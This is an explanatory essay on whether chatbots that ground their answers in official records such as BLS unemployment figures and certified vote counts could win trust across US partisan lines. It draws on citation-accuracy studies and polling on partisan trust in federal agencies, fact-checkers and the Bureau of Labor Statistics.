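# Whether anchoring AI answers to official records can earn trust across partisan divides

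## What does it mean to anchor an AI answer to an official record?

People put factual questions about politics to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini: whether unemployment is rising, who won a county, when voter registration closes. A chatbot can answer from what its underlying model absorbed in training, or it can look the matter up. Anchoring means designing the system so that it takes its factual statements from named official records and credits those records in the answer. An official record is a figure, result, rule or document that comes from the public body responsible for it, such as a jobs figure from the national statistical agency or a certified vote count. (The psychological bias called anchoring, in which the first number a person hears pulls later guesses towards it, is unrelated.)

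Anchoring an AI answer to an official record is attractive because readers have to trust only the agency that published the record, not the chatbot company. But trust in public agencies differs by party and, in the United States, shifts with who holds the presidency.

### What counts as an official record

Some official records create the fact they report. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Iceland's parliament voted on 28 May 2026 to hold a referendum that August on whether to resume talks on joining the European Union. The date was 29 August because parliament had set it, so no other source could be more accurate. Filing deadlines and certified election results are also legal facts of this kind. A certification settles who takes office, but not whether officials counted every ballot correctly,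 which is a matter for recounts and courts.

A measured statistic is different because it estimates a quantity that would exist even if nobody counted it. The US unemployment rate is a standard example. Each month Census Bureau staff interview people in about 60,000 households, following a procedure that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes in *How the Government Measures Unemployment*. Interviewers ask what people did in a particular week, not whether they are unemployed. A computer then classifies people as unemployed if they had no job, were available for work, and had made at least one active effort to find work in the previous four weeks. Reading job advertisements is not enough, though workers awaiting recall from a layoff count as unemployed even if they have not searched. The BLS says there is a 90 percent chance that its estimate of the number of unemployed is within about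 300,000 of what a full census would find. A person can dispute the definition and still accept the count. Occasionally the figure is missing, as in October 2025, when a government shutdown stopped data collection and left the month without an official unemployment rate.

Other statistics are published early and revised later. The monthly count of jobs on company payrolls comes from a separate survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *The Employment Situation* (2026) that it revises each month's number twice as late replies arrive, then once a year checks the series against tax records that cover nearly all jobs. These revisions have themselves become a political dispute. The bureau first put job growth for September 2026 at 29,000 and a month later at 60,000. In December the figure was revised down to 3,000, according to Money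 Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), a page that collects the bureau's data. Each number was official when it was published, so an anchored answer about payrolls is incomplete without a date. The unemployment rate is also an estimate, but the bureau does not revise it month by month in this way.

Agency advice fits the word "record" least well. A vaccine schedule or a dietary guideline combines evidence with a judgement about which risks and costs are acceptable, and an agency can change it even if no earlier measurement was wrong. A chatbot can accurately report that an agency recommends something, but that doesn't show that the recommendation is wise.

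A fact-checker's verdict belongs in none of these groups. Fact-checkers choose which of public figures' claims to check, gather evidence (often official records) and publish a rating. The choice and the rating are judgements by an organisation that is not responsible for the underlying fact. Chatbots easily blur the difference between such a verdict and an official record. In the Icelandic study, which tested an AI system for answering questions about the European Union, the site the system cited most when searching the web was a doctoral student's fact-checking project. Expert reviewers repeatedly objected that the system had cited a secondary report when a primary source was available.

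### From the question to the citation

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, traced how chatbots get from a question to a sourced answer. They collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from the four companies behind these chatbots.

When a question arrives, the model either searches or answers directly from its training. If it doesn't search, it has no record to anchor its answer to, however good the agency's website is. Of the 1,000 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, lists current rates and statistics among the subjects that prompt a search, and established facts among those that do not.

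If the model searches, it first turns the question into a short query. Nearly 80% of users' prompts were longer than 20 words, but almost every query was shorter than 15. Later searches add dates, places and names, so a vague question about jobs might become a search for the unemployment rate in November 2026.

A search engine then returns pages, on average 43 per question for ChatGPT and 14 for DeepSeek, and software passes their text to the model. The search can return an outdated official figure, and this error is hard to notice. For example, the BLS release of 6 November 2026 put unemployment at 4.1%, and the release of 4 December replaced that with a figure for November. A system that retrieves the older page will accurately quote and cite a real government record but still give an out-of-date answer.

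The model then writes an answer using both the retrieved pages and its training, and the system attaches links to particular passages. Amani and colleagues split the answers into single claims and checked each against the pages. The citation beside a claim supported it only 30 to 46% of the time. Many of the other claims were supported by a different citation in the same answer, or by a page the system had retrieved but never cited. The researchers found no source for 15 to 20% or more, and those claims were also the least accurate.

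Invented links have become rare, making up 1 or 2% of citations in the same study. A more common problem is a real page that does not support the sentence citing it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between the two problems and cites a 2025 benchmark in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that more searching made their cited claims less accurate, even though the links still worked and were relevant. Finding that a link leads to a relevant government page therefore does little to confirm the claim it is attached to.

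### Three strengths of anchoring

The weakest form of anchoring is an instruction to prefer certain sources, which the operator writes into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation. Nothing forces the model to follow the instruction. In the Icelandic study, a list of trusted sites raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%.

A curated corpus is stricter, because the system can retrieve only from a closed collection of vetted documents. The Icelandic team built theirs from about 670 articles written by experts for Evrópuvefur, a state-funded information service at the University of Iceland. Software finds the articles closest in meaning to the question and supplies them to the model. Such a system cannot cite a partisan blog, because the collection contains none. It also cannot answer questions the collection does not cover, and these articles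 dated from 2011 to 2013. When the software found nothing suitable, the answer was usually that the material was insufficient. Reviewers judged that the system had answered about half the questions, compared with nine in ten for open web search.

Web search restricted to chosen sites comes close to this. Anthropic's tool lets operators limit results to specific domains, so a developer could restrict a chatbot to the BLS website. The agency, rather than the developer, would then control what is in the collection. In both designs, the model still writes the sentences and can misstate what it retrieved.

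Verbatim display removes that last risk because the software shows the record's own words or table, with a link, and the model does not rephrase them. Somebody still has to choose which record to show, for which month, and how much of it. Anthropic's citations, for example, carry up to 150 characters of source text, enough for the bureau's statement of the unemployment rate but far too few for its definition of an unemployed person.

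### One figure, word by word

Suppose a user asks for the latest US unemployment rate on 5 December 2026. The record to use is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation News Release* (2026), which came out the day before and covers November. An answer might read:

> The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026. That is the share of the labour force who had no job, were available for work and were actively looking, estimated from a survey of about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the figure on 4 December. The job market remains strong.

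| Words in the answer | What they are | Where a reader could check them |
|---|---|---|
| "4.0% in November 2026" | Record | The figure in the bureau's release |
| "the share of the labour force who had no job … about 60,000 households" | Method | The bureau's definitions and technical notes |
| "The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the figure on 4 December" | Attribution | The name and date on the release |
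| "The job market remains strong" | Interpretation | Nowhere in the release |

A link at the end of that paragraph supports what it says about the record, the method and the attribution. The link doesn't support the word "strong", though it appears to support the whole paragraph.

Economists who read the same release that morning disagreed about how to describe it. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, collected reactions from celebratory to alarmed. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because, he reasoned, nearly everyone who wants a job already has one. Rainey was gloomier. He attributed the lower rate to thousands of people leaving the labour market and reported that payrolls shrank by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000.

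The choice of verb can also add interpretation. The jobless rate went from 4.1% in October to 4.0% in November. Rainey wrote that it "fell". Newsroom America's headline, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026), used "holds", while the article repeats the bureau's own phrase, "changed little". "Fell" is arithmetically correct, but the bureau's wording is probably the easiest to defend, because a tenth of a point is about 170,000 people and a single month's count may be off by about 300,000.

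The payroll figure shows the same problem more clearly. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports the loss in its headline, but the bureau says a monthly change in payrolls has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant. A chatbot that writes "employers are cutting jobs" and links to the release is citing the correct figure, but the figure is too small to support the claim.

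*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured this kind of overreach in long, cited research reports from seven AI systems. An automated judge scored each conclusion from 1 to 5 by how far it went beyond the documents cited. On every system and every set of questions, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, the level the researchers regard as materially misleading. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85 to 93%. Those reports had to weigh many conflicting documents, so the rates should not carry over to a one-line answer about unemployment. A designer could delete the sentence about a strong job market from such an answer, but if the user asks whether the economy is doing well, the system can't answer without interpreting the figures.

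### Trust, belief and use

Even a perfectly anchored answer can succeed or fail with its reader in three ways. Stated trust is how much people say they trust a source in a survey. Belief change is how a person's beliefs differ before and after seeing an answer. A researcher can measure it, for example, by asking people to estimate the unemployment rate, showing them the chatbot's reply and asking again, ideally with a comparison group that sees no reply. Uptake is whether people choose a system and keep using it, which is measured by their behaviour rather than their opinions.

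Any of these can easily occur without the others. Someone who distrusts federal statistics and thinks unemployment is about 8% might say 5% after reading the answer but still distrust the bureau, perhaps because they have no other number to use. A second reader trusts the bureau completely and already knew the rate, so the answer changes no belief. Uptake depends on price, speed and which app came with the phone. Plenty of people could use a chatbot all day for email and code without believing what it says about elections, and others might think highly of a government-run chatbot they never open. A reader could also accept the 4.0% figure but object to the word "strong" and switch to a competitor.

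Better citations guarantee none of the three. Amani and colleagues explicitly excluded trust and persuasion from their study, and the Icelandic reviewers assessed sources rather than what ordinary readers believed after reading the answers. Similarly, a 30-point gap between Republicans and Democrats in stated trust in an agency would not predict how far apart they will be after reading its figure, or whether they will use the same chatbot again the next day.

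## How does trust in fact-checkers and official statistics differ by party?

Republicans in the United States are much warier of fact-checkers than Democrats are. The party that trusts federal agencies less changes with the presidency. Republicans trusted them less while Joe Biden was president, and Democrats' trust fell sharply after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. This evidence comes from surveys, which measure stated trust, and the answers vary considerably with the wording of the question. The partisan trust gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who trust a source.

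### Fact-checkers and the news media

Pew Research Center asked Americans in February and March 2019 whether fact-checking by news outlets and other organisations tends to deal fairly with all sides or to favour one side. Walker and Gottfried (2019), in *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor…*, reported that 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought it favoured one side. Independents split almost evenly, but 65% of those who leaned Democratic and 37% of those who leaned Republican called fact-checkers fair.

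The question did not separate newspapers' own fact-checks from those of specialist organisations, and in the same survey 89% of Republicans said news organisations favour one side, as did 57% of Democrats. Both parties rated fact-checkers better than news organisations, but the difference was much larger among Democrats, so the gap between the parties was wider for fact-checkers.

That survey is more than seven years old, and no later national survey seems to have repeated the question. In 2020, Pew asked a similar question about social media companies labelling elected officials' posts as inaccurate or misleading. Roll Call's *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says* (2020) reports that 73% of Democrats approved of the labels, while 71% of Republicans disapproved. But someone could oppose such labels on free-speech grounds and still think fact-checkers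 are fair.

Both surveys date from Trump's first term, so they can't show whether the gap changes when the other party wins the presidency. The closest recent evidence is about the news media as a whole. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) polled 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026, with funding from USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data. *State of the Facts 2026* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 45% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats thought the media rarely or never base their reporting on facts. In March, the polling firm SSRS (2026) found that 60% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats had very little or no confidence in the mass media. Republicans were therefore far more suspicious of journalists than Democrats were, even with a Republican in the White House, and they were probably more suspicious of fact-checkers too.

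### Federal agencies

AP-NORC also asked how much people trust information about the government from 15 sources, including federal agencies. Between the summers of 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from the agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. A 46-point Democratic lead became an 8-point Republican lead. The share of independents rose slightly, from 37% to 41%.

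The key findings in AP-NORC's report mistakenly describe these as the shares with "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust. They are the shares who answered "a moderate amount" or higher, as the report's chart shows and the press release from AP-NORC (2026) correctly states.

The share of Republicans with high trust in what federal agencies tell them hardly changed, going from 8% to 9%, so the recovery in Republican trust comes almost entirely from people who now trust agencies moderately. Among Democrats, high trust fell from 30% to 12%. Among all adults, it fell from 18% to 11%, the largest drop for any of the 15 sources, according to USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026).

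The 8-point Republican lead in 2026 may not be real, since the margin of error is about 6 points for each party, but the changes since 2024 are much too large to be due to chance. In September 2020, near the end of Trump's first term, 56% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans had at least moderate trust in federal agencies, so a Republican president doesn't automatically make Republicans the more trusting party. The parties' trust levels moved far apart under Biden, and Trump's return brought them close together again.

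Other pollsters have recorded similar reversals with different questions. In one survey, covered in E&E News' *Only 1 in 3 Americans trust the government, survey finds*, Republicans' trust in the federal government rose from 10% in 2024 to 42% in 2025, when Democrats' trust was 31%. Ipsos' *The shifting political landscape of what we trust* reports that in August 2020, under Trump, 45% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats tended to believe statements from government officials. Around the 2024 election, under Biden, the figures were 35% and 59%. Pew's *Republicans' Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound as Democrats' Views Shift More Negative* (August 2025) reports the same switch for both agencies.

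All of these surveys are American. A US president can replace the heads of federal agencies. Trust may swing less in countries where a new government has less control over its statistical office.

### Gaps by topic and by agency

The parties are now further apart on particular topics than they were in Trump's first term, according to *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report on the same AP-NORC poll. Sixty percent of Democrats and 32% of Republicans trust federal information about crime "only a little" or "not at all". For the federal budget, the shares are 61% and 42%.

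Vaccines are the one topic without a substantial gap between the parties. About six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents have little or no trust in what the federal government tells them about vaccination recommendations and safety, though their reasons may well differ. One Republican, Jeremy Cove of Missouri, told the reporters that he trusts the administration's guidance on vaccines but disagrees with it about climate change.

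Election results don't fit the reversal either, since Democrats still trust them more. Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders report that 44% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans had high trust in government certifications of election results in the summer of 2026. The Democratic share had fallen from 65% two years earlier, but the Republican share had risen only slightly. State and local officials, not the president's appointees, certify the count, which may be one reason a new president did so little for Republicans' confidence. Republicans already distrusted vote counts in April 2022, when the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 adults about 12 government statistics. Among Republicans, the share who distrusted the national vote count exceeded the share who trusted it by 51 points. Among Democrats, trust exceeded distrust by 60 points.

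In that 2022 poll, with Biden in office, Democrats trusted all 12 statistics more than Republicans did, including ocean temperatures and the inflation rate. The pattern was more mixed in February 2026, when YouGov found that 82% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans considered Immigration and Customs Enforcement untrustworthy. The figures for the Justice Department were 53% and 15%. But more Republicans than Democrats distrusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (36% against 26%) and the Environmental Protection Agency (30% against 20%), although Trump's appointees were running both. Trust in an agency evidently depends on what it does as well as on who is president.

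### The dismissal of the statistics chief

The Bureau of Labor Statistics drew little public attention as a partisan issue until 1 August 2025, when it published its jobs report for July. The bureau revises each month's payroll count twice as late replies arrive, so the report also included the second revision for May and the first for June, which together removed 258,000 jobs. The correction was large but not unprecedented, and *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) ranked it 28th among 482 releases since 1985. The previous average was about 79,000, counting both upward and downward revisions.

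Hours later Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, a Biden nominee. He alleged that she had "faked the Jobs Numbers" before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, and that the new figures were "rigged" to make Republicans look bad. As evidence, he cited overstatements of job growth of about 818,000 and 112,000. Both numbers come from revisions the bureau itself published to correct its early estimates. They show that those estimates were too high, but not that anyone had tampered with them.

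Economists who had served under both parties defended Erika McEntarfer, the fired labor statistics commissioner, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data* (2025). The left-leaning Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* notes that the bureau operates without direction from the Labor Department and that most of its staff are career civil servants. Bloom and colleagues write that the administration has never presented evidence of incompetence or manipulation. One of them, Groshen, once ran the bureau, so she is not a disinterested judge, but two of her three coauthors work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank.

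The public was less sure. On 9–11 August, YouGov showed 1,635 adults Trump's explanation and then asked whether the firing was justified. Among Democrats, 64% said no and 3% said yes. Among Republicans, 38% said yes and 9% said no, leaving about half undecided. Another YouGov survey, reported that month, asked about approval rather than justification and found that 50% of adults disapproved and 27% approved.

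YouGov's *Trust in Government Statistics* (2025) found that 54% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans trusted "the data reported about the economy by the federal government" in March 2025, five months before the firing. In September, a month after the firing, The Economist/YouGov (2025) found that 29% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans trusted the data. In YouGov's survey of 17 February to 1 March 2026, 22% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans did, a gap of 45 points.

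The firing does not explain all of this. Thousands of federal employees, including many statisticians, left or lost their jobs in Trump's second term, and experts had warned that data quality might suffer. Some of the Democrats' loss of trust may be a reasonable response to that. The Republican figures are harder to explain, because a Republican president accused the bureau of faking its numbers, yet Republicans' trust in federal economic data did not change for a month and then rose. Perhaps they thought the accusation applied only to the people he had removed.

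Beliefs about the accuracy of the unemployment rate also shift with the president's party, even though the bureau's definition of unemployment did not change between administrations. In the last three years of Trump's first term, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think that the government undercounts the unemployed. Under Biden, Republicans were more likely to think so. In early August 2025, YouGov found that 54% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans thought so.

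Bloom and colleagues tried to measure the firing's effect on economic uncertainty. They used the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index, which tracks how many newspaper articles contain terms related to uncertainty about economic policy. Its daily average rose about 50%, from 251 in the week before the firing to 378 in the week after. But other news may have contributed to the rise. The revisions were alarming in themselves, and Adriana Kugler, a Federal Reserve governor, announced her resignation that same afternoon.

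Subtracting the usual effect of large revisions reduced the rise from 127 points to 118. The economists then found 253 Google News articles from that week containing the word "uncertainty", of which 47 (18.6%) also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau. If the firing caused the same share of the rise, it added 22 points to the index, or 9%. Based on earlier estimates of how much output falls when the index rises, that would have cost the economy roughly $20 billion, compared with the bureau's annual budget of $704 million.

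The $20 billion is a rough estimate. Bloom and colleagues got $73 billion when they instead compared the amount of coverage of McEntarfer with that of Kugler. The index is an imperfect measure of trust because it reflects what newspapers print, so front-page stories about a fired statistician can raise it even if no reader has lost faith in the unemployment rate. It also can't show whether Republicans and Democrats reacted differently. The polls are better evidence on that, though they can't separate the effect of the firing from everything else that happened in 2025.

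### How much the wording matters

SSRS found almost no partisan gap in trust in federal statistics, three weeks after YouGov found a 45-point gap on federal economic data. SSRS asked 1,030 adults on 19–22 March 2026 whether they tend to trust federal statistics or tend not to. Fifty-three percent of Republicans and 50% of Democrats said they tend to trust them, a difference that is not statistically significant. Among independents, 39% said the same.

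| What people said | Survey | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| They trust the economic data that the federal government reports | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 67% | 22% |
| They tend to trust federal statistics | SSRS, March 2026 | 53% | 50% |
| Federal agencies' statistics are generally accurate | SSRS, March 2026 | 44% | 49% |
| They have at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies | AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | 49% | 41% |
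| They have high trust in government certifications of election results | Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, July–August 2026 | 29% | 44% |

All five rows date from 2026, under the same president. Sampling may explain part of the difference between YouGov and SSRS. YouGov's respondents volunteer for an online panel, whereas SSRS recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses, which is usually the better method. But sampling alone is unlikely to explain the difference between a 3-point gap and a 45-point gap. The YouGov question mentions both the federal government and the economy, and Democrats had strong feelings about both. SSRS asked about statistics, and elsewhere in its poll gave the unemployment rate, the population count and obesity figures as examples.

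Other answers in the SSRS poll support this reading, since 69% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans had very little or no confidence in the federal government. Many Democrats must therefore distrust the government and still tend to trust its statistics. Ipsos found something similar around the 2024 election. The parties had split over whether to believe government officials, but confidence in government records remained high, though a smaller split was beginning to open there too.

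The SSRS result is only partly reassuring, because a question with only two answers couldn't detect a drop from strong trust to weak trust. The share of Democrats with high confidence in federal statistics fell from 33% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. The true partisan gap in trust on a particular figure, such as the monthly unemployment rate, could lie anywhere between the SSRS and YouGov results. An experiment that randomly split one sample in half and gave each half a different wording would narrow that range.

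### What people accept as fact, and from whom

AP-NORC also asked what would make people consider a piece of information factual. Sixty percent said they would be extremely or very likely to do so if it was based in data. The share was 49% for verification by scientists and 39% each for verification by an academic institution and by a nonpartisan source. For verification by federal agencies it was 19%, down from 29% in 2024, according to AP-NORC's full results. An AI bot or agent came last, at 9%.

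People are not always good judges of what persuades them, and few would admit to a pollster that they believe whatever their own side tells them. Twelve percent said that agreeing with someone politically would make them very likely to consider that person's information factual. Still, the results complicate anchoring, because an unemployment rate is based on data, which should convince most people, but it also comes from a federal agency, which should convince about one in five. Seventy-one percent said it is extremely or very important that factual information comes with an explanation of how it was gathered, and an answer about unemployment can provide that in a sentence about the household survey.

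Adults trust chatbots less than the agencies that chatbots might cite. In the latest results, 7% of adults had high trust in information about the government from a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, and 71% had little or none, the worst result for any of the 15 sources. Trust was even lower in 2024, when 3% had high trust and 81% had little or none. Over the next two years, the share who get such information from a chatbot at least once a day rose from 6% to 11%.

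People also use federal sources they say they distrust. Sixty-two percent of adults have looked something up on a federal government website, although only 44% have even moderate trust in information from federal agencies. But AP-NORC found that to check whether news about the midterm elections is true, 37% turn first to an internet search, 4% to a chatbot and 3% to a federal agency.

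## What does that split predict for an AI that defers to official sources?

Whether distrust of an agency carries over to a chatbot that relies on it depends on why people distrust the agency. Someone who rejects an unemployment figure because it makes a president they oppose look good will probably reject it from a chatbot too. Someone who rejects it because a party leader called the bureau corrupt might accept the same number from a source that no leader has attacked. Someone who has watched the bureau for years and concluded that its errors favour one side might change their mind if its track record improved.

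### Why partisans trust different sources

Motivated reasoning means weighing information in a way that favours conclusions one would like to be true. It is hard to detect because a Democrat and a Republican can read the same news without bias and still disagree if they started from different beliefs. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. About 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions on subjects such as crime and refugees, each time giving a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then read a message saying the right answer was higher or lower, and judged whether it came from a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies. Because they had just rated both directions equally likely, the message carried no information about whether the source was truthful. Yet people thought messages that suited their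 party were 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful than messages that didn't.

Thaler describes this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, plus one extra term:

> new log odds = old log odds + weight of the evidence + φ × motive

The odds here are the odds that the source is truthful, and φ is the person's susceptibility to motive. The evidence in the experiment had zero weight by design, so only motive could move the odds. Nine points is a modest effect, and it can't be used to estimate what share of a real trust gap comes from motive, because the experiment removed every other reason to believe or doubt.

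Cues from party leaders explain rapid changes in trust better than people's values do, since values don't change that fast. In New Hampshire, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in trust in science agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention grew from 10 to 64 points between March and July 2020. *Elite Cues and the Rapid Decline in Trust in Science Agencies* (Hamilton and Safford, 2021) concludes that the cues came first, as they had with climate change. But leaders can't always dictate trust. Republicans didn't lose faith in federal economic data when Trump accused the Bureau of Labor Statistics of faking its numbers.

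The remaining explanation is that people infer a source's reliability from its record or its apparent leaning. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that people can do this fairly carefully and still go badly wrong. Voters rarely learn the truth about an issue directly, so they check sources against their own reasoning.

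Suppose a voter's hunches correlate only 0.1 with the truth. A perfectly accurate source will then correlate only 0.1 with those hunches. Now suppose the hunches also correlate 0.05 with the conservative position on each issue. An outlet that always repeats the conservative position, regardless of the facts, will correlate 0.05 with the hunches, so to the voter it will look about half as accurate as the perfect source. (These numbers are only an illustration, and the full model is more complicated.) The voter's one mistake was to assume that their own reasoning was unbiased. Reading more widely may not help, because in the model people who see every source can end up as divided as people who see only one.

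Americans have some reason to suspect federal information. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, 55% of adults said the president's political beliefs have a great deal or quite a bit of influence over it, and 26% said the same of agency employees' beliefs. People who see that much presidential influence should trust a federal statistic less when they distrust the president. But the share of Republicans who saw it rose from 45% under Biden to 55% under Trump, while their trust in federal agencies was also rising. Apparently they mind the influence less when the president is from their own party.

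A trust gap that reverses when the presidency changes parties is consistent with all of these explanations, so we can't use it to choose between them. A better test is how people react to unwelcome news from a source they trust. If they judge the source by its record, they should believe the news. If they reason toward the conclusion they want, they should resist it. If they follow their leaders, their reaction should depend on what those leaders have recently said about the source.

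### The best case against fact-checkers and agencies

Critics can be right that fact-checkers are biased even if no one lied. Suppose an organisation's verdicts are all correct, but its staff find one party's exaggerations more interesting and check more of them. The tally of false ratings will make that party look more dishonest even if both exaggerate equally, so a reader could accept every verdict and still be right to reject the tally as a measure of honesty. Many verdicts also require judgement, such as whether a true figure misleads without its context. Staff who mostly share one outlook will tend to make those judgements in the same direction, and they may not notice, since people generally underestimate their own biases.

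Critics of official agencies have their strongest case on pandemic advice. *Follow the scientists?* describes how scientists became visible advocates for health policies that clashed with values such as individual liberty and economic well-being. When the same official estimates how many infections a school closure would prevent and then recommends the closure, a parent has reason to wonder whether the recommendation shaped the estimate. In early 2020, US health officials also discouraged the public from wearing masks, then began recommending them in April. New evidence can justify a reversal like that, but someone who remembers how confident the first advice sounded may reasonably trust the next advice less.

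Confidence in scientists to act in the public interest was 86% in January 2019 and 69% in a similar survey in May 2023, according to *Why So Many Americans Are Losing Trust in Science* (Mills, 2023). Republicans expressed more trust in science than Democrats did until about 2000, according to *The Strange New Politics of Science* in Issues in Science and Technology. That history doesn't fit well with the explanation Mills says many people give for declining trust, which is a longstanding Republican denial of science.

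The critics' case is much weaker for counts than for advice. The bureau's record seems unlikely to explain why the two parties have taken turns doubting the unemployment rate. A chatbot that reports an agency's counts and recommendations in the same tone therefore exposes the counts to doubts that are mostly about the advice.

### How much of the gap is cheering?

People lose nothing by giving a wrong answer to a poll, so they can use their answers to show support for their party. When a Democrat is president, a Republican who thinks the economy is doing well may tell a pollster that it is doing badly. Political scientists call this expressive responding, which means giving survey answers that are more partisan than one's actual view. Researchers usually test for it by paying a random part of the sample for correct answers and seeing whether the parties' answers move closer together.

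Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, set out the logic in a small model. A Democrat chooses between two answers, one of which flatters Democrats and has, in this person's view, a probability *p* of being right. If *c* is the pleasure of cheering and *I* the payment for a correct answer, the Democrat gives the flattering answer whenever

> c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

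Suppose *p* is 30%. Without payment, a taste for cheering of 0.4 is enough to make someone cheer. A payment worth 1 on the same scale raises that threshold to 0.8, so some people stop cheering. If *p* is 50%, the threshold is zero regardless of the payment, because the person has no better answer to give.

That is why Bullock and colleagues also paid some people for admitting they didn't know. Paying for correct answers shrank partisan gaps by about 55% and 60% in their two experiments, and paying for "don't know" as well shrank them by about 80%.

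Later studies mostly point to less partisan cheering than that. Across 44 American studies, payments and other prompts to answer sincerely shrank partisan gaps by about a quarter on average. *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior* (Peterson and Iyengar, 2021) concluded that cheering inflates factual disagreements only modestly. In a July 2020 survey reported in *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, disagreements about COVID-19 persisted when wrong answers cost people money.

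Two experiments from the spring of 2025 reached opposite conclusions. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans to forecast inflation before the 2024 election and again in March 2025. Some could earn up to $10 if their forecast was accurate a year later. In March 2025, with Trump in office, Democrats without this incentive expected inflation of 14.9% on average, and Republicans expected prices to fall by 1.6%. With the incentive, Democrats expected 6.3% and Republicans a fall of about half a percent. Over the two surveys, the incentive reduced the difference between the parties' forecasts by roughly 70%. Extreme answers account for much of this reduction, though. The median forecasts in March were 5% for Democrats and 1.8% for Republicans without the incentive, and 4% and 2% with it.

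Soon afterwards, the political scientist Matthew Graham asked more than 2,800 adults to predict economic figures that the government had not yet published, so nobody could look them up. Some were offered $2 for a correct answer. The gap between the parties was 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) quotes Graham as saying that the gap "appears to be mostly genuine". The smaller bonus may be one reason his result differs from Rholes and Wabitsch's. Another may be that their respondents made more wild guesses, which payment could reduce.

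None of these experiments can directly correct a trust poll, because "Do you trust the Bureau of Labor Statistics?" has no right answer that researchers could pay people to give. Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) found in Gallup's daily data that questions about society are more open to partisan answering than questions about a person's own finances. A question about federal data is about society, so polls probably exaggerate the real gap in trust, but by an unknown amount. If partisan cheering made up a quarter of the 45-point gap that YouGov found in early 2026, about 34 points would remain.

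Some of what looks like cheering may also carry over into everyday life. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, argue that partisans give flattering answers even when they know, or could have worked out, something less flattering. A person who could have worked it out may just have stopped at the first convenient thought, which isn't lying. They may read a chatbot's answer the same way, with nobody paying them to think harder.

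Partisans' news choices are less divided than their stated trust. Gallup/Knight Foundation (2021) tracked what people clicked on a news platform that showed each article's source. Of every 100 articles that partisans opened, 36 came from politically sympathetic sources, 33 from neutral ones and 31 from opposing ones. This mild preference seems sincere. Peterson and Iyengar found that paying participants for accuracy did not change which sources partisans consulted, and that the same people's web browsing was just as divided.

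### A worked example

Suppose a reader gives the claim "unemployment fell last month" a 40% chance of being true, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics then affirms it. How much the reader should raise that estimate depends on how often they think the bureau affirms such claims when they are true and how often when they are false.

A trusting reader and a doubting reader might both expect 40 of 100 claims like this one to be true and 60 to be false. The trusting reader thinks the bureau affirms 90% of the true claims (36) and 10% of the false ones (6). So 36 of the 42 affirmed claims are true, and an affirmation raises this reader's belief from 40% to 86%. The doubting reader agrees about the true claims but thinks the bureau would also affirm 60% of the false ones (36) to please the president. Half of the affirmed claims would then be true, so this reader's belief rises only to 50%. Belief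 would stay at 40% only if the reader thought the bureau affirmed false claims as readily as true ones.

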